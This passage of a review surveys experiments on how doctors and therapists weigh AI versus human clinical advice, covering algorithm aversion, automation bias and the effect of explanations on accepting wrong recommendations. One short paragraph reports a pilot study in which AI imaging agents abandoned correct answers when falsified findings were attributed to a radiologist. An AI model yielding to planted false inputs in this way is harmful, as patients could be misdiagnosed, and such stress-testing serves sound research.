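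Still, the researchers did not randomly assign which physicians saw errors. The two groups took part two years apart, and the second averaged ten years of experience, compared with six in the first. Both groups reported similar attitudes to AI and similar knowledge of it, which makes a general shift in attitudes a less likely explanation. But half the advice in the second experiment also came with arrows, which may have improved participants' opinion of the source overall. A direct test would randomly vary when the first incorrect advice appears and check whether ratings of later, correct advice fall further for the AI than for the radiologist.

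### Slower answers to AI advice

People can also be warier of AI advice without rejecting it more often. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether X-rays showed a broken bone. Each image came with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured", and participants agreed or disagreed with it. They judged the same 196 images twice, once with advice labelled as AI and once with advice labelled as human. In the first experiment the human advice supposedly came from other participants, and in the second from trained radiologists. Each experiment had 46 participants, and roughly a third or more of the advice was wrong.

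Participants took longer to respond to AI advice than to radiologists' advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. In the first experiment, they agreed with both sources equally often. In the second, agreement differed only for correct advice that a bone was intact, which participants accepted 92% of the time from radiologists and 88% of the time from AI.

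To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues modelled each answer as a race between two counters, one for "agree" and one for "disagree". Both rise as the person examines the image, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. An AI label could slow the "agree" counter because the advice seems like weaker evidence, give "disagree" a head start, or raise the thresholds so that either answer needs more evidence.

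Higher decision thresholds under the AI label fitted the data best. For correct advice in the first experiment, the "agree" counter had to rise about 0.39 units further under the AI label, at about 4 units a second. This adds roughly a tenth of a second, close to the delay the researchers observed. Raising both thresholds slows the decision without favouring either answer, so a person can hesitate over AI advice and still accept it as often as a colleague's.

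The evidence for this is weaker in the second experiment. The probability that the "agree" threshold was higher for correct AI advice fell from 99% to 82%, and the probability for disagreeing with correct advice was only 31%. The effect of a general readiness to agree with any adviser was also five to 30 times as large as the effect of the label. It is also unclear whether doctors hesitate in the same way. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case and took no longer when the advice came from AI.

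### Newer experiments with practising doctors

Gaube and colleagues ran both X-ray experiments before chatbots were widely used, so the ratings in particular reflect attitudes at that time. Researchers in psychiatry have used a version of the same design. Outside psychiatry, the closest recent experiment seems to be the one in *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026). In late 2025 the researchers surveyed 372 Danish general practitioners, more than 80% of whom said they knew of generative AI. The doctors estimated the probability that a patient had a urinary tract infection, then saw a positive or negative result and estimated it again. Some were told the result came from an AI tool that drew on the patient's records, and others that it came from a dipstick, the strip test doctors routinely use on urine. The stated accuracy was the same for both.

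Dipstick results moved the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and AI results by 10.9, or 41% less. About a third of the doctors in the AI group barely changed their estimates on most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. This is algorithm aversion in how much the doctors actually relied on the results, although the comparison is with a familiar test, not a colleague.

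The source of a result also affected treatment. The dipstick and the AI tool were both described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (0.80/0.40), and a negative one should divide them by three (0.60/0.20). If the chance of infection starts at 50%, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%, so doctors should adjust their estimates more after a negative result. They did so with the dipstick. With the AI tool, they adjusted about as much as they should after a positive result but too little after a negative one, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

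One likely reason the label mattered here and not in radiology is that a radiologist can check advice against the image, whoever it came from, whereas the general practitioners saw only "positive" or "negative" and had to take the tool's accuracy on trust. Doctors who doubted the stated figures for a hypothetical tool would have had good reason to revise their estimates less. Huang and colleagues also recorded a numerical estimate before and after the result, which can pick up small shifts that a choice between accepting and rejecting would miss. And doctors may be as wary of a stranger's opinion as of a new AI tool, in which case comparing AI with a colleague would show no difference even though doctors give both less weight than a dipstick result. When the doctors explained what had influenced their use of the AI result, many mentioned scepticism or a lack of transparency, but none mentioned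 accountability or liability.

A pilot study by Roy, Rashid and Mia, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (August 2026), used a version of the design to test AI agents that read medical images. The top-tier model gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. However, the format of the finding changed along with its source.

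In two registered field experiments, patients relay the suggestion to the doctor. He and Xia (2023), in *Human-AI collaboration*, planned to have trained patients consult doctors on a Chinese website, report chest pain, and say that either the site's AI or another of its doctors had suggested a possible heart problem. The plan divides 300 doctors among six versions of the message. He and Xia assume that 15% of doctors normally reach the correct diagnosis. At that rate, groups of 50 would reliably detect a change only if the figure rose to nearly 40%. Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, registered an experiment with between 288 and 960 physicians, in which the patient mentions a diagnosis from AI, one from a friend of a friend, or none. The group with no diagnosis supplies the baseline missing from the X-ray experiments, but a friend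 of a friend is a much weaker authority than a radiologist.

Neither registration includes results. He and Xia also planned to count how many of the recommended questions each doctor asks, which would show whether the source of a suggestion changes how doctors gather evidence as well as what they diagnose.

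## Psychiatrists and psychologists judging AI and human advice

In an experiment published in 2023, researchers at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital applied the label design from radiology to depression care. They recruited 83 psychiatrists, most of them residents (doctors still training in the specialty), who read notes from four visits by an invented patient, Jane Smith. Next to each note, a dashboard showed a short summary and a treatment recommendation. All the psychiatrists saw the same text, but some, chosen at random, read that an AI had generated it, while the others read that Jane's own psychiatrist had written it.

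Some of the summaries and recommendations were flawed. At the second visit, Jane was improving on her medication, but the recommendation was to lower the dose. At the third, the summary left out her side effects and serious stresses in her life. At the fourth, both the summary and the recommendation were poor. The psychiatrists rated each summary's accuracy, usefulness and coverage of important information, as well as their own confidence in using it. They also rated how far they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane.

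| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI label | Psychiatrist label |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The researchers had expected higher ratings for AI because clinicians in earlier interviews had spoken well of such tools, but found algorithm aversion instead. For summaries, the label made a difference of 0.41 points whether the summary was good or bad, nearly two-thirds of the 0.65-point difference between good and bad summaries. The incorrect summaries still averaged 2.95, close to the middle of the scale, even though the psychiatrists had the full notes to compare them with. A busy clinician who reads a summary instead of the full note would have less chance of spotting what it left out.

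The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations by 0.48 points and of incorrect ones by only 0.11, which could easily be chance. The data don't establish that the source stops mattering when advice is bad. The two effects differ by 0.37 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.78, which includes zero. Ratings of the incorrect recommendations were also so close to the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall further. If the pattern is real, this caution is unhelpful, because psychiatrists would discount good advice from an AI without becoming more critical of its bad advice.

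The label had the largest effect on general impressions, such as whether a summary was useful. It had a smaller effect on ratings of accuracy and no significant effect on ratings of whether the summary included the important information. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists went back to the full note to answer the last two questions but answered the others from a general feeling about AI. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on an exploratory analysis of many separate ratings, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

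### What the psychiatrist label added

The human advice in this experiment was labelled as coming from Jane's psychiatrist, who had treated her and might know things that the notes left out. Giving it extra credit could therefore be sensible, and marking it down would also mean criticising the colleague responsible for her care. The X-ray experiments instead compared a machine with an unfamiliar radiologist who had a similar record.

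The researchers tested one version of this second explanation, that reluctance to criticise a colleague raised the ratings, by checking whether residents preferred the psychiatrist more strongly than senior doctors did. Residents showed no stronger preference, but the estimate had a standard error of 0.23 points, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference as large as the label effect. A closer comparison would attribute the human advice to a psychiatrist who, like the AI, had only read the notes.

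The participants also made no treatment decisions, so the experiment shows an aversion in ratings and leaves open whether the label changes reliance.

### Wrong advice and the choice of antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) recorded which antidepressants 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 cases: five with no advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with an incorrect one. The researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different machine-learning model, to stop clinicians forming a view of any one model's accuracy.

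There is rarely a single right antidepressant, so five specialists in psychiatric drugs scored 24 options for each patient, giving the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0. One incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines recommend other drugs over it.

| | Score of chosen drug (0 to 1) | Confidence in choice (1 to 5) | Helpfulness of advice (1 to 5) |
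|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 | 3.67 | |
| Correct advice | 0.384 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Incorrect advice | 0.299 | 3.62 | 3.40 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices with incorrect advice than with no advice. Correct advice improved their choices slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. The small gain on the eight cases with correct advice and the larger loss on the four with incorrect advice nearly cancelled out, so the clinicians scored 0.356 with the tool and 0.357 without it. A tool that was wrong less often might have helped overall, while more frequent errors would probably have done harm.

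The clinicians also often relied on the tool too little. Copying its top recommendation every time would have scored 0.667, nearly twice the clinicians' score. Even when the tool recommended a drug that the specialists considered best, the clinicians' choices scored only 0.384 on average. Some of that gap may reflect reasonable disagreement with the specialists, since the score measures agreement with their consensus, not patient recovery. The clinicians did not generally defer to the tool, but its errors still made their decisions worse.

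The clinicians rated incorrect advice as less helpful, but only by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. That difference is too small to conclude that they recognised the bad advice and followed it anyway. The averages also don't show whether the clinicians who followed a bad recommendation were the ones who rated it lower. Their confidence barely changed, so it was little help in noticing that their choices had become worse.

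The psychiatrists in the Canadian experiment marked incorrect recommendations down by well over a point. Their task was probably easier, because lowering the dose of a drug that is working conflicts with basic guidelines. A poor choice among two dozen antidepressants is harder to spot, particularly when it is listed first and the other four options are reasonable. Low ratings for obvious errors are therefore weak evidence that clinicians would catch subtle ones.

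Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not familiar at all". Yet greater familiarity was associated with higher ratings of helpfulness (a correlation of 0.32), as well as slightly more confidence and slightly worse choices. These are correlations based on self-reported familiarity, so they don't show that learning about AI causes these differences.

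Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from bad advice. Clinicians' choices scored lowest, at 0.262, when an incorrect recommendation came with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. With no explanation, the score was 0.298. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the experiment gives no sign that this kind of explanation helps clinicians catch errors, but it doesn't establish that the explanation led to worse choices than giving none.

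No clinician in the experiment received the same incorrect recommendation from a colleague, so the results can't show whether the harm depended on the advice coming from a machine.

### Agreement with the clinician's own view

Clinicians' existing views can also affect how convincing they find a recommendation. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a vignette with assessments and triage advice (how urgently patients need care and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the advice more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical when it did not. The abstract does not report the sample size or the size of these effects.

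Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, in which people favour what fits their existing beliefs. The acceptance result alone is weak evidence for that, because a therapist who ignored the AI completely would still appear to accept its advice whenever it matched her diagnosis. The reliance rates in the hotel-review and dermatology experiments don't have this problem because they exclude cases where the advice matched the participant's own judgement.

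Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own view can also be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a therapist correctly decides whether a referral is urgent 70% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62). The AI alone is right in 24% of cases and the therapist alone in 14%, so when they disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time (24/38). The therapist should therefore trust the AI's answer much more when it matches hers. But she would be mistaken to keep her own answer every time they disagree, because she would be wrong in about 63% of those cases.

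If she were instead right 85% of the time, the AI would be right in only 41% of disagreements, and she should usually keep her own answer. The self-described experts' scepticism could therefore be good judgement or stubbornness, depending on how accurate they were.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and in therapy they often won't be. In the earlier example, the therapist's intake form reads "probable depression". If that note leads her to ask mostly about depression, and an AI then drafts a formulation (an account of what is causing and maintaining the patient's problems) from the interview transcript, the AI will have mostly answers about depression to work from. Its agreement would feel like a second opinion but add little evidence. A similar problem would arise if the AI read the same misleading note.

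Health Education England, which was responsible for training the NHS workforce, distinguishes two errors that can follow: accepting AI output uncritically because it matches the clinician's intuition, and rejecting it without proper consideration because it doesn't. The first is harder to detect because it often leaves the decision unchanged. The only effect is then that the clinician is more confident than she should be, or that the therapist no longer thinks she needs to ask a question about bipolar disorder.

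### When the AI contradicts a first assessment

Clinicians sometimes change their initial judgement. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 420 primary care physicians in the United States to judge whether a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral. The physicians then received a randomly chosen recommendation from an AI tool and made a final decision.

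| Changed their decision | AI advised against treatment | AI advised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| At first thought the patient unsuitable | 18% (6 of 33) | 67% (20 of 30) |
| At first thought the patient suitable | 22% (39 of 181) | 5% (8 of 176) |

The paper reports these results as percentages and odds ratios, from which the counts can be calculated. Among physicians who had thought the patient unsuitable, disagreement with the AI raised the share who changed their decision by 49 percentage points. Among those who had thought the patient suitable, it raised the share by 17 points. Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, so not every change after a disagreement is due to the AI.

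Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians feel more pressure to comply when an AI recommends doing something. They may be right, and students in Skitka's written scenarios also leaned towards whichever source called for action. But the researchers did not assign the physicians' first assessments. Only 63 of the 420 physicians thought the patient unsuitable, and this small minority may have been less sure of their view before they received the advice. Recording physicians' confidence beforehand would help to separate the two explanations.

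Of the 30 physicians who received AI advice to treat against their first judgement, 20 changed their decision, but only eight said they would have decided differently without the AI. Some may not have noticed its influence or may not have wanted to admit it, so asking clinicians how much an AI affected them is likely to understate the effect.

These results contrast with those of Bashkirova and Krpan, whose participants resisted advice that contradicted them. Primary care physicians have less specialist training in mental health, which may make them more willing to defer. Neither vignette experiment compared the AI with a human adviser, so we can't tell from them whether agreement with the clinician matters more than the source of the advice.

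When two advisers have the same stated accuracy, labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a psychiatrist gives a clinician little information about a particular patient, whereas her own assessment draws on everything she has read about that patient. The Canadian results fit this. Changing a recommendation from incorrect to correct raised ratings by 1.4 points under the AI label and 1.75 under the psychiatrist label, while changing the label raised them by half a point at most. A correct recommendation is usually also the one a trained psychiatrist would have made herself, so part of the apparent effect of quality may come from agreement with her own judgement.

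To separate them, researchers would have to record each clinician's first diagnosis, then randomly vary whether the advice agrees with it, whether the advice is correct, and whether it appears to come from an AI or a colleague. Cases where the advice agrees with a wrong first diagnosis would be particularly informative, because nobody would correct the error.

### Guessing who wrote the advice

Psychologists seem to prefer human advice much more strongly when they have to guess the source. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, took readers' questions from a Swedish newspaper's mental health column and paired the published expert answers with answers from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Forty psychologists and three psychotherapists, all licensed, rated the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers had removed giveaways such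 as bullet points.

The raters guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. They scored GPT-4's answers higher than the human answers for emotional empathy (3.45 versus 3.05 out of 5) and for motivational empathy, the drive to respond to someone's needs (3.66 versus 3.27). They also scored GPT-4's answers slightly higher for scientific quality (3.46 versus 3.21), but that difference could be due to chance.

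The scores look very different when sorted by who the raters thought had written each answer. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, and those they attributed to AI averaged 2.42. Raters preferred the answer they believed to be an expert's about 94% of the time. Franke Föyen and colleagues describe this as a bias towards perceived expertise.

The gap of 1.7 points is about four times the label effect on summaries in the Canadian experiment, but beliefs about authorship may not have caused it, because nobody assigned those beliefs. A psychologist who finds an answer cold and generic may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case the low opinion produced the guess. The two can also reinforce each other. The result does show that these clinicians associated good advice with human authors, an association that was wrong for these texts.

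The study also used only six pairs of texts, and the researchers stopped recruiting at 43 raters instead of the planned 64. One columnist had written about two-thirds of the expert answers, so GPT-4's advantage might shrink against a different columnist. The advice was for newspaper readers, so the clinicians judged its quality but did not use it to make decisions themselves.

### What therapists say they would trust

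The 18 practising US psychotherapists in Kuang, Pope and Zhang, *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (2026), described their use of text-generating AI tools as cautious. They were most comfortable using them for tasks they considered low-stakes, such as drafting session notes, writing homework for clients or brainstorming. They trusted the tools less when a task called for clinical judgement, when someone else controlled how they used them, or when the tools threatened to intrude on the relationship with the client. The researchers describe a "hand on the wheel" rule, meaning that therapists trusted the technology as long as they felt in control of it.

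They also worried about commercial incentives, pressure from insurers and the lack of clear rules from their organisations, which had little to do with accuracy. These concerns could affect whether a therapist opens the tool at all, but an experiment that only varies the label on a piece of advice won't capture them.

Paperwork and judgement are harder to separate than the therapists' rule implies. One interviewee let software record sessions and write the notes, which the therapist then edited. Another asked for a three-paragraph case conceptualisation, or formulation, to brainstorm. Either output can supply a hypothesis. If the drafted note leaves out a week of unusual energy, the therapist editing it has to remember to add it. Otherwise, the next reader has one less reason to ask about bipolar disorder. The third visit in the Canadian experiment contained this kind of omission.

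Feeling in control also does little to protect clinicians from incorrect advice. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were free to choose any drug, and incorrect advice still made their choices worse. The interviews are useful evidence of when therapists are willing to use AI, but not of how often these therapists would notice an error in a note they were editing.

### AI formulations, supervision and risk assessment

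Research on AI in the training and supervision of therapists has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (Da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 sources, most of them from 2022 or later. Many of the sources measured whether trainees felt more confident, whether they liked the feedback, or whether software scored a session as a human would. Da Silva and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as proof of clinical skill.

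Some of this work does measure behaviour. In one randomised experiment in the review, 151 people with no training as therapists practised with a simulated client. The share of their replies that reflected the client's words back was 91% higher with automated feedback than in the comparison group, and still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. Advice from a machine can therefore change how people conduct a conversation. But the experiment tested whether feedback taught a skill, not whether people would follow incorrect feedback. This matters because in another study in the review, about 15% of an AI system's live feedback was entirely incorrect, while 87% of participants found the feedback helpful.

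Psychotherapy trainees also respond well to AI supervision when they don't know its source. Cioffi, Ragozzino and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Technologies Support Clinical Supervision?*, collected 71 ratings of three pieces of feedback on the same case. One came from ChatGPT, one from ChatGPT with a prompt about Gestalt therapy, and one from an experienced supervisor. Trainees rated the prompted version's feedback higher than the other two for professional guidance, and about the same as the supervisor's for relational and emotional qualities. But each source supplied only one text, so the result might reflect what those three texts happened to discuss. Trainees also reported only their satisfaction, not what they would do next with the client.

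Studies of case formulation have similar gaps. Kitchen and Johnston (2026), in *Is There a Role for Artificial Intelligence in the Multidisciplinary Team?*, presented a case of treatment-resistant schizophrenia to about 50 clinicians, 32 of them consultant psychiatrists, and separately to GPT-5.2, then compared the themes each produced. This can show whether an AI identifies the same themes as consultants, but not how consultants would respond to its formulation. *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* (2026) studied trainees who were given ChatGPT's help while learning to write formulations. Its five participants, two of whom had no hours of clinical practice, were too few to estimate how often trainees adopt a mistaken formulation.

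The closest match to the therapist with the intake form is *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness*, which surveyed 131 clinicians in nine NHS Talking Therapies services in England. In these services, an AI tool can collect information from patients before their assessment. The clinicians compared assessments with and without that information and reported on their wellbeing, mental workload and performance. Feeling better prepared is a real benefit, but a therapist can also feel well prepared because she has taken a wrong hypothesis from a note. The survey relied on clinicians' own reports, so its results could not distinguish between these cases.

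None of these studies of supervision and formulation measures whether therapists make worse decisions after incorrect AI advice, or whether they would also do so after incorrect advice from a colleague. The commentary *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns of automation bias in the profession, but its main experimental evidence for this bias comes from physicians.

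The answer would matter most for suicide risk. The review by da Silva and colleagues includes software that detects whether a crisis counsellor carried out a risk assessment during a call. The software's accuracy does not show whether the assessment was adequate or what the counsellor did afterwards. To study both, researchers could give therapists a filmed interview and a risk score that is either correct or misleadingly low, labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. They would then record whether each therapist asks about plans and access to means, draws up a safety plan or arranges urgent care, because therapists' ratings of the tool would not show whether they had skipped any of these steps.

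## Doctors given wrong AI advice

There is more evidence on wrong AI advice in general medicine than in psychotherapy. In most of the general medicine experiments, doctors have only their own judgement to help them recognise that the advice is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, also showed doctors the outcome of every decision, so that they could discover the error.

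The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, and read that an AI system had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After deciding whether to give a patient the drug, they learned whether that patient recovered. The classification was false, because the chances of recovery were identical in both groups. The drug worked equally well for all patients in one experiment and had no effect in the other.

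At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Working drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
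| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug was useless, the physicians believed a false classification and came to believe that the drug worked. When the drug did work, the classification led them to withhold it from patients who would have benefited. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients.

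### How the choice of patients limited the evidence

The physicians decided whom to treat, so they also decided what evidence they would see. These are the expected numbers for the useless drug, at the average treatment rates:

| Out of 30 patients | Treated, recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 16 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| "Low" | 8 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

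A physician who mainly notices treated patients getting better sees 16 successes in the "high" group and eight in the "low" group, so the AI system seems to have been right. To see that the drug is useless, she must compare 16 recoveries among 23 treated patients with five among seven untreated ones. Both rates are about 70%, but with only seven untreated patients the comparison is unreliable, and the 95% interval around the difference extends about 40 percentage points either way. A physician who treated every "high" patient would have no untreated ones to compare them with.

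The physician gives the drug where she expects it to work, and the recoveries then seem to support her expectation. A therapist uses a similar confirmatory strategy when she asks only about symptoms she expects to find.

Still, the physicians had enough evidence to do much better. If they had ignored the labels and pooled all 60 patients, they would have seen that about 24 of the 34 treated patients recovered, as did about 18 of the 26 untreated ones. The interval around the difference in recovery rates extends only about 23 points either way, which is narrow enough to reject an effectiveness of 50 or 60.

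The ratings also hardly changed between the experiments, although the drug's true effectiveness fell from 50 to 0. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. The physicians therefore seem to have judged the drug by how many of its recipients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. Some may have understood "effectiveness" to mean the recovery rate among treated patients. That would explain a rating near 70, but not the 20-point gap between the two groups, since treated patients recovered equally often in both.

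### What the AI label added

Vinas and colleagues did not test the same classification with a human source or include a group of physicians who saw no classification. In an earlier experiment by the same team, internet users without medical training behaved much like the physicians, although nobody told them that the classification came from AI. The new results show that physicians can hold on to a false classification despite contrary evidence, but not that they do so because it came from AI. In the first experiment with physicians, their general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not predict how many patients they treated.

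The physicians' deference may have been reasonable, because they knew nothing about the disease and the label was the only information they had about each patient. Doctors also learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. But this argument is weaker for the final ratings than for the first few patients, because the physicians gave those ratings after seeing 60 outcomes.

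The task was also far simpler than real practice. The physicians saw no medical histories, and they judged a drug from a tally of patients, which doctors would rarely do in practice. Medicine relies on controlled trials partly because such tallies mislead. Participants also qualified as physicians by reporting their profession on a survey platform.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in medicine is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. As Sánchez describes, the radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI system, which gave them reason to trust it. The system then gave wrong suggestions on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from about 80% to 20% among the inexperienced ones.

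As in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, these falls in accuracy reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The AI's error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The study is still good evidence that experience reduces this kind of error but does not eliminate it.

Omission errors have received less attention. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The size of this effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used deliberately difficult cases. But the result matches Skitka's finding that students with a computer aid missed events when the aid failed to flag them.

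### Doctors trained to question AI

Chatbots differ from image-reading software because doctors can choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

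Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. Scores for the leading diagnosis were about 18 points lower among physicians given the altered recommendations.

The effect on a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation is probably larger than the average effect. The average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points. The average also includes physicians who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

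This training did not make physicians in the trial immune to wrong AI advice. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial could not measure how much it helped, as Sánchez points out. Some benefit is plausible, since Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about them. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a colleague. A later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt for physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

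### Distrusting advice and accepting it anyway

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations on 21 short cases. Eleven were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Yet they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before anyone told them which were wrong.

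These averages show that lower trust across a group does not guarantee that the group will reject bad advice, though they do not show whether the same person distrusted a recommendation and then accepted it. Participants even had an unusual chance to learn, because after each case they saw whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points accordingly.

Participants were still right 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. This was a small pilot study, and the researchers did not check participants' professional credentials. The sample was mostly from nursing, so the results are weak evidence of how physicians would do on the same cases.

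### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining an AI's recommendation helps doctors spot errors. They gave 15 cases to each of 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be correct. The students then received a recommendation from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. About half also saw a written explanation of the recommendation.

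In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug for abnormal blood fats. The explanation compared his test results with recommended targets and gave reasons for choosing atorvastatin over fenofibrate. A language model can produce an equally fluent argument for the wrong drug, so fluency does little to help a student judge whether a recommendation is right.

When the AI was right, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability by 4.9 points. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so the average effect was a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Patients whose cases the AI got wrong would not share in this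 gain, because explanations make the AI's errors harder to catch.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' revisions. If there are five options and the AI's errors fall evenly on the four wrong ones, a recommendation that is right 73% of the time multiplies the odds that the recommended drug is correct by 0.73/(0.27/4), or about 10.8. A student who first gave that drug a 30% chance should raise it to about 82%. When given explanations, students revised their answers as if the AI were right 88% of the time when its advice was correct, and 79% when it was wrong. Those revisions would raise the 30% in this example to 93% and 87%, respectively.

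The difference between those two figures suggests that students recognised some, but not enough, of the errors. Explanations also worsened their calibration by making them more certain of their answers even when the AI was wrong.

Explanations of wrong advice made students do worse even when the AI showed its uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation resolves the doubt that the probabilities were meant to create.

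Radiologists appear to have gained more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and short histories. Some worked without AI. The rest received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with the bare diagnosis.

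Part of this advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave a step-by-step argument and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but the data on wrong advice offer little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step arguments, and 25% to 31% of the time with only a diagnosis.

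Doctors agreed with GPT-4's wrong answers much more often when it gave a ranked list. When the first entry was wrong, 63% to 80% of their answers matched it. This is surprising, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. However, GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, so the cases themselves may explain some of the difference.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Explanations improved average accuracy in both, and neither gives good evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

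### Ignoring advice that is right

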